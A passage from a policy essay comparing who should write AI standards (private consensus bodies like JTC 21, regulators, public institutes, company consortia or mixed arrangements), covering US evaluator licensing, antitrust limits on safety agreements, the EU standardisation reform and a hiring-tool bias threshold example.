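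These objections apply to licensing people for using approved methods. A licence could instead cover things experts already understand, such as conflicts of interest, a minimum level of access to the model, and penalties for hiding a result. The department could add requirements on methods as the science improved. Anthropic's draft would rule this out. It would also override state laws on outside evaluation of frontier models, so only Congress could raise the standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

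Even a careful evaluator would have limited influence under the draft. To block a model, the department would have to make its own case in federal court, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the evaluator's findings. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

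### Antitrust law and agreements on safety

Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

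The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. The US Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove an agreement, since each may have reached the same conclusion alone. A promise by rivals to delay new models would risk being found unreasonable, because it resembles an agreement to limit supply. In 1978, the court rejected a similar safety defence from an association of engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held, in effect, that only Congress can decide that competition is harmful.

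Agreements on how to test a model are much easier to defend. If Anthropic and Google use the same method to measure whether their models help with biological weapons, each can still release whatever it likes, and customers can compare the results. A rule that nobody may release a model that fails the test falls in between. A court would weigh the rule's benefits against the lost competition and ask whether the companies had set the pass mark so that only their own models could reach it.

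An open standards body lowers the antitrust risk, but only for some agreements. A 2004 US law requires courts to weigh the benefits and harms of a standards organisation's work instead of condemning it automatically. If an organisation that has notified the authorities loses a case, it pays actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. To qualify, an organisation needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum would probably fail this test because its members are all large developers. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, and it excludes agreements on prices or on dividing up markets.

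The European Commission's competition guidelines similarly treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms.

These conditions matter because companies have used open bodies to shut out competitors. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model electrical code, which many American states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic tubing at its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 to 390. Although the steel companies had followed the association's rules, the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to give the largest of them immunity from antitrust law, because the company had an economic interest in the outcome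 and no public accountability.

A developer that packed a committee on AI testing could face the same kind of claim. But a committee that kept its procedures fair could publish a test for biological risk with little legal exposure. Its member companies could not safely use the committee to agree to stop training new models until January. They would need an antitrust exemption for that, and most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could also order a pause, and then the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

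## Who should write the standards: the arguments compared

A committee of competitors can lawfully publish a safety test if its procedures are fair, but it may still be the wrong body to choose the test. People who want private standards bodies to keep choosing tests appeal mainly to expertise, while those who want public bodies to take over at least part of the job appeal mainly to democracy.

### The argument from expertise

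Industry associations are the most consistent defenders of the present system. BDI's *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), the position of the main federation of German industry, calls the system "a key driver of the Single Market's success" and recommends preserving its strengths. Applied to AI, the case for private standards bodies goes like this:

1. Regulators lack the expertise to write technical requirements for AI.
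2. The people who have that expertise work mainly in industry.
3. The need for consensus stops companies from writing rules in their own favour.
4. Public review corrects whatever self-interest remains.
5. Private standards bodies should therefore write the requirements.

The European Commission has cast doubt on the claim that regulators lack expertise. In other fields it can hire outside consultants to assess a standard when its own staff don't know enough, but for AI it decided to rely on two units of its AI Office and on the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission concluded from the February 2025 review of JTC 21's drafts that it "has the necessary expertise" to assess them.

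That is the Commission's opinion of itself, given before it had cited any AI standard. Reviewing a standard is also easier than writing one. An official who can see that a bias test is too vague for two laboratories to repeat may not know how to design a better one. In the same reply, the Commission warned against depriving JTC 21 of "much needed technical industry expertise".

The Commission has too few experts to write a full set of standards. This is a weaker reason for private authorship than an inability to understand the subject would be, because governments can hire more experts. They already employ specialists in aircraft and medicines, which are not much simpler than recruitment software. Private committees are short of experts too, as JTC 21's convenors admitted when they appealed for new members.

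Experts on frontier models work mainly in industry. But statisticians, psychologists and employment lawyers have studied hiring tests for decades, many of them at universities and public agencies. The companies that make hiring software know how their own products work and hold the data on who applied and who was selected, but a regulator that could demand the data would depend on them much less.

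Consensus filters out self-interest when companies want different things, but it also filters out strict proposals, because strong opposition from software companies prevents consensus just as strong opposition from trade unions does. If the unions want "shall" and the companies want "should", the committee can most easily agree on "should", or on a sentence vague enough to satisfy both.

The rejection of the first draft of EN 18286 showed that public review can have consequences. But review favours people who have time to respond. In 2025, the Commission asked for evidence on how to reform European standard-setting and received 200 contributions, most of them from business associations, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025). ETUC called this "normal", because standard-setting is "an activity primarily for business and by business", but added that other groups must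 be able to take part when a standard affects them.

The argument is strongest for subjects like the format of a log file, where companies have most of the knowledge and little to gain from a bad standard. It is weakest for the acceptable level of bias, because companies have a lot to gain from a bad standard and their knowledge isn't enough to decide what level is acceptable.

### The argument from democracy

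The opposing argument starts from what the standards decide:

1. Some requirements in AI standards settle contested questions of value.
2. Settling such questions for everyone requires democratic authority.
3. Private standards bodies lack that authority.
4. Public bodies should therefore make these choices.

*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a paper in political theory, proposes three tests for when a legislature may delegate decisions to experts. The experts should be free from undue influence by people with a stake in the result, they should reason soundly and draw on a wide range of expertise, and their technical authority should be balanced with democratic accountability. The paper finds serious shortcomings in the EU's use of CEN and CENELEC. Part of its evidence is the disputed figure that more than half of JTC 21's members represent corporate interests. However, the committee's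 secrecy would be a problem under these tests even if companies were in the minority.

The paper gives central banking as an example of delegation to experts. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to reach it. In the euro area, the treaties require "price stability" without giving a number, and the European Central Bank itself defined it as 2% inflation. Unelected experts thus turned a vague legal phrase into a threshold, much as JTC 21 would if it put a number on "acceptable" risk.

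The ECB has a claim to democratic authority that JTC 21 lacks. National governments appoint its top officials, who cannot work for a commercial bank while in office and must answer questions in the European Parliament. Members of JTC 21 may work for companies whose products the standard will govern, and the public may never learn their names. So a body needs more than expertise to have democratic authority, but it does not need parliament to vote on every number it sets.

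Defenders of CEN and CENELEC can reply that a standard acquires public authority when the Commission cites it. The European Ombudsman also found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable. But the Commission receives one finished text. If JTC 21 submitted a bias standard with a minimum selection ratio of 0.80, officials who preferred 0.90 could either accept 0.80 or reject the standard and perhaps wait another year. The Commission would have more of a real choice if the committee submitted several thresholds and explained whom each would help and harm.

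The argument does not justify public authorship of every standard. Deciding how a computer should record the time of an event, for example, does not require democratic authority. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, takes a similar view in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. It wants standards to "remain technical tools supporting legislation" and not to regulate working conditions or collective bargaining. It also wants each standardisation request checked for compliance with fundamental rights before the standards bodies start work. An assessor could then have asked who was supposed to define the word "acceptable" in the AI Act's rules on risk.

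That leaves definitions, thresholds and the choice of metric for public bodies. The division is imperfect because a test method can also contain a value judgement. The machines that measured tar in cigarettes left open the holes that smokers cover with their fingers. A bias test that counts only completed applications would miss people who gave up when the software asked for a welding licence. Public bodies can let engineers write the test methods, but they need the power to examine and reject those methods.

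### How five kinds of author compare

Besides private consensus bodies and regulators, governments could use a public technical institute such as NIST, accept standards from a group of companies, or divide the work.

| | Private consensus body | Regulator | Public technical institute | Company consortium | Mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on products, weaker on rights | Strong on law, often short of engineers | Strong on measurement | Strongest on members' own products | Can combine several kinds |
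| Independence | Depends on who can afford to attend | From companies, but less from politicians | From companies, but less from government | None from its members | Depends on who decides last |
| Legitimacy | Indirect, through national bodies or open membership | Direct, through legislation | Borrowed from the government it serves | Only among its members | Good if a public body makes the value judgements |
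| Speed | Usually years | Often years | Varies | Often fast | Loses time when work changes hands |
| International reach | Widest for ISO and the IEC | Ends at the border, though exporters may follow | Depends on reputation | Wherever members sell | Depends on the private partner |
| Ease of revision | New drafts and ballots | Hard, as it may need new legislation or consultation | Moderate | Easy | Can differ for each part |

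These are general tendencies, and examples from other fields show how much depends on the task.

**Private consensus bodies.** In 2018, trade unions and employers noticed that no gloves on the market gave hairdressers the best possible protection. They began developing a standard with glove manufacturers. ETUC coordinated much of the work, and laboratory trials confirmed that the test methods were reliable. CEN and ISO adopted the result as a joint standard in 2025. Workers initiated this standard through the private system, and it applied internationally from the start. But it took seven years, even though employers and employees both wanted better gloves.

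**Regulators.** Adaptive headlights dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. American rules assumed separate high and low beams, so carmakers could not use adaptive headlights there. In 2013, Toyota asked the US road safety regulator to change the rules. SAE, a private engineering body, published a test method in 2016, but the regulator did not allow the headlights until 2022, after Congress had ordered it to act. By then, European drivers had been using them for years. A regulator that put a test for language models into its rules could be just as slow to update it for each new generation of models.

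**Public technical institutes.** NIST has had a famous success and a famous failure in cryptography. In 1997, it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard. It published 15 designs for anyone to attack and chose one by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard and spread around the world. In 2006, NIST published a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Because the full design was public, two Microsoft researchers were soon able to show that whoever had chosen the method's constants might be able to predict its output. In 2013, leaked documents implicated the US National Security Agency, which had helped write the standard, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. ISO had standardised the same method, so its system of national voting had not caught the problem either.

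The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested that a proposed EU institute for AI benchmarks could address the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers poorly. CEN and CENELEC resist this kind of competition in cybersecurity, where the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. According to CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards*, the two organisations want the EU's cybersecurity agency to write its own certification specifications only as a "last resort fallback option". Their members sell standards, so they have a financial interest in the outcome as well as a view on quality.

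**Company consortia.** A group of technology companies designed the USB-C plug and published the design in 2014. The IEC adopted it, and since the end of 2024 an EU law has required it on new phones. An earlier voluntary agreement among phone makers had let Apple keep its own connector and offer an adapter. The companies were good at designing a plug but could not make all their competitors use it. They had little reason to design a bad plug, whereas AI developers who write a test of their own models benefit from making it easy.

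The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest equivalent in AI. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek organisation that promotes open technology, defends a broader group of unofficial bodies. It points out that many of the most important software standards come from organisations that work openly but lack formal EU recognition. This is a good argument for using such organisations, but not for using a closed group of developers.

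**Mixed arrangements.** Under American rules on babies' cribs, a private body can keep the standards up to date and a public agency can stop it from weakening them. ASTM, the private body, for years allowed cribs with a side that slides down, some of which trapped and suffocated babies. A 2008 law told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt private standards for such products or write stricter ones, and in 2010 the agency banned the traditional drop-side design. When ASTM revises one of these standards, the new edition normally becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the agency, unless the agency finds within 90 days that the change does not improve safety.

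The crib system depends on an agency that reviews each revision carefully within 90 days. That is feasible for cribs, where both sides agree that a design that kills babies is unsafe. An agency would need more time to decide whether a new fairness metric is an improvement.

### The "twin track" proposal

In 2025, Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, proposed dividing the work by type of standard. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their plan.

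CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would still write the standards that mainly help products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety protection. The European Commission would preside over the drafting of what Yeung and Shaw call "socio-technical" standards, which affect many groups in many settings. These include standards where the interests of the people affected conflict directly with the provider's, and standards where there is significant political debate about the need for protection. The Commission would issue them as common specifications after an open public discussion.

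They regard JTC 21's standards for high-risk AI as a good example of work that needs the more public process. They also see the committee's failure to meet its August 2025 deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to step in, but the Commission did not take it. In April 2025, a Commission spokesperson mentioned only "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. By February 2026, the Commission had ruled out common specifications for the time being.

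An important advantage of the plan over the present system is that the Commission would run the drafting and so hold the minutes and drafts itself. It could no longer refuse a request for them on the ground that they were on someone else's platform. It could still rely on the exceptions in the law on access to documents, but applicants would at least have an institution to ask.

But sorting the standards would be difficult. Health and safety standards would stay with the private bodies, even though the dispute over hot appliances was about how many burns to accept. Political debate is also an unreliable test. A harmful clause may attract no debate because nobody outside the committee has noticed it, and campaigners or companies could start a debate to move a standard to the body they prefer. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria and procedures.

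One standard can also contain both kinds of work. The standard on bias needs a rule on test sample size, which is mostly a statistical question, but it may also need a threshold, and setting that is not mostly statistical. Sending the whole standard to the Commission would give officials a lot of technical drafting that they are short of staff to do. Sorting individual requirements would be more practical than sorting whole standards.

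The plan would also need a change in the law, because the AI Act allows common specifications only when the normal process has failed. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ wants to keep them as a last resort and notes that critics fear a parallel route within the standards system. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), in its *Policy brief*, considers the copyright in common specifications unresolved, which matters for public access and for compatibility with international rules. The Commission might need ISO's permission to reuse an ISO text, for example, but exporters might have to run two tests if it wrote a different one.

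Finally, a process run by the Commission can be unfair. When the Commission organised the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, model developers had much better access than other organisations. Yeung and Shaw want "open, transparent public dialogue", but the law would have to require it, because the Commission does not always provide it voluntarily.

### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

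The EU is already changing its law on standard-setting, but not in the way Yeung and Shaw want. The European Commission (2025) traces the revision to its competitiveness plan of January 2025. The Commission regards slow standards as one of the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, the German commission on workplace safety standards. On 6 October 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. The proposal is numbered COM(2026) 780, and national ministers will discuss it in the Competitiveness Council, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government summary. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal, and neither had done so by early December.

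EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes several changes that would affect who writes standards and how fast:

- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.
- Other standards organisations could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised.
- Companies could use interim documents to support a claim of conformity before the full standard is ready.
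- Common specifications would remain a "targeted fallback measure".

The Commission expects these measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. That would not have helped much with AI. The Commission first asked for the AI Act standards in 2023 and cited EN 18286, the only one finished, in October 2026. That standard took less than four years and was still too late for the original rules.

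Competition from other organisations could make more difference. CEN and CENELEC can miss a deadline and keep the job, partly because the Commission has nobody else to give it to. The interim documents are risky because companies could build their procedures around them and would then have a reason to oppose any stricter requirement in the final text.

The proposal would also require standards organisations to publish a list of the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ. Conflicts of interest would be easier to spot if the list also named experts' employers and consultants' clients. The Commission also wants to put standards that support EU law in free public repositories, so people would no longer have to request copies.

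The proposed New Standardisation Regulation would give European and national bodies stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively. SMEunited, the European association of small firms, fears that the proposal would reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, according to its statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). On 3 December, SMEunited and two other organisations called for stronger representation, as set out in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). ETUC had earlier asked for a greater commitment to inclusiveness, whatever else politicians decided.

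The Commission would strengthen its own role through an Expert Centre on European Standardisation, which would provide "strategic steering" and coordination between policies (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Officials could use the centre to identify value judgements before a request goes to a committee, but its announced purpose is broader and more geopolitical. Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president, argued that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow" when he presented the plan.

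A second reform, the Omnibus IV legislative package, would add common specifications to more EU laws, using a procedure that ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ says differs from the one in the new proposal. Kommerskollegium had warned that extending them before the main revision could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. In any case, JTC 21 will probably write most of its current standards under the 2012 rules, because Parliament and the Council often need more than a year to agree on a law.

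### Who would decide whether the hiring tool passes

The hiring tool passes on error rates and fails on selection rates, so the result depends on who chooses the metric.

| Arrangement | Metric | Threshold | Test procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consensus body, on the approach of the current EU drafts | JTC 21, or the provider if JTC 21 leaves it open | The provider | JTC 21 |
| Regulator | The Commission, with a vote by national governments | The same | The same, probably with outside advice |
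| Public technical institute | The institute | Legislators, or nobody | The institute |
| Company consortium | The software makers | The software makers | The software makers |
| Twin track | The Commission, after public discussion | The same | The same |
| Work divided by requirement | A public body | A public body | JTC 21, subject to public review |

If JTC 21 left the metric and the threshold open, the provider could choose equal error rates and pass. A group of software makers would have a reason to choose whichever metric most of their products already met. An institute like NIST would be well placed to publish all the measures side by side and show how much improving one would worsen the others, but an employer would still not know which result was good enough.

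A regulator could adopt the four-fifths rule, under which the tool would fail. The regulator would then have to defend that choice to employers who want only qualified candidates and to applicants who want equal chances. It would also have to specify how many applications to test and how to handle missing data and groups of only five people. The twin track would give the Commission the same work, because the Commission would be responsible for the whole standard on bias.

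Dividing the work by requirement suits this case best. The public body would choose the metric and the threshold, and decide what happens to a tool that misses the threshold. If a tool's selection ratio fell below 0.80, the public body might require the provider to justify its criteria and look for a less discriminatory alternative, instead of failing the tool automatically. JTC 21 would write the rules on samples, small groups and missing data, and could update them in the same way as the crib standards are updated. The public body could block an update that weakened the test, and only it could change the threshold.

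The rejected welding applicant would then know who had decided that a licence was a fair criterion. She could complain to a member of parliament or ask a court to review the decision, neither of which is much use against a committee whose members she cannot name. She might still lose, and a new government might abandon the threshold, as the American government is trying to do with the four-fifths rule. Companies would then have to adapt again.

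The public body might also refuse to choose, as EU legislators did when they wrote "acceptable", so the arrangement needs a default. Until someone with the authority sets a threshold, JTC 21 could at least require every provider to publish the same set of fairness measures.
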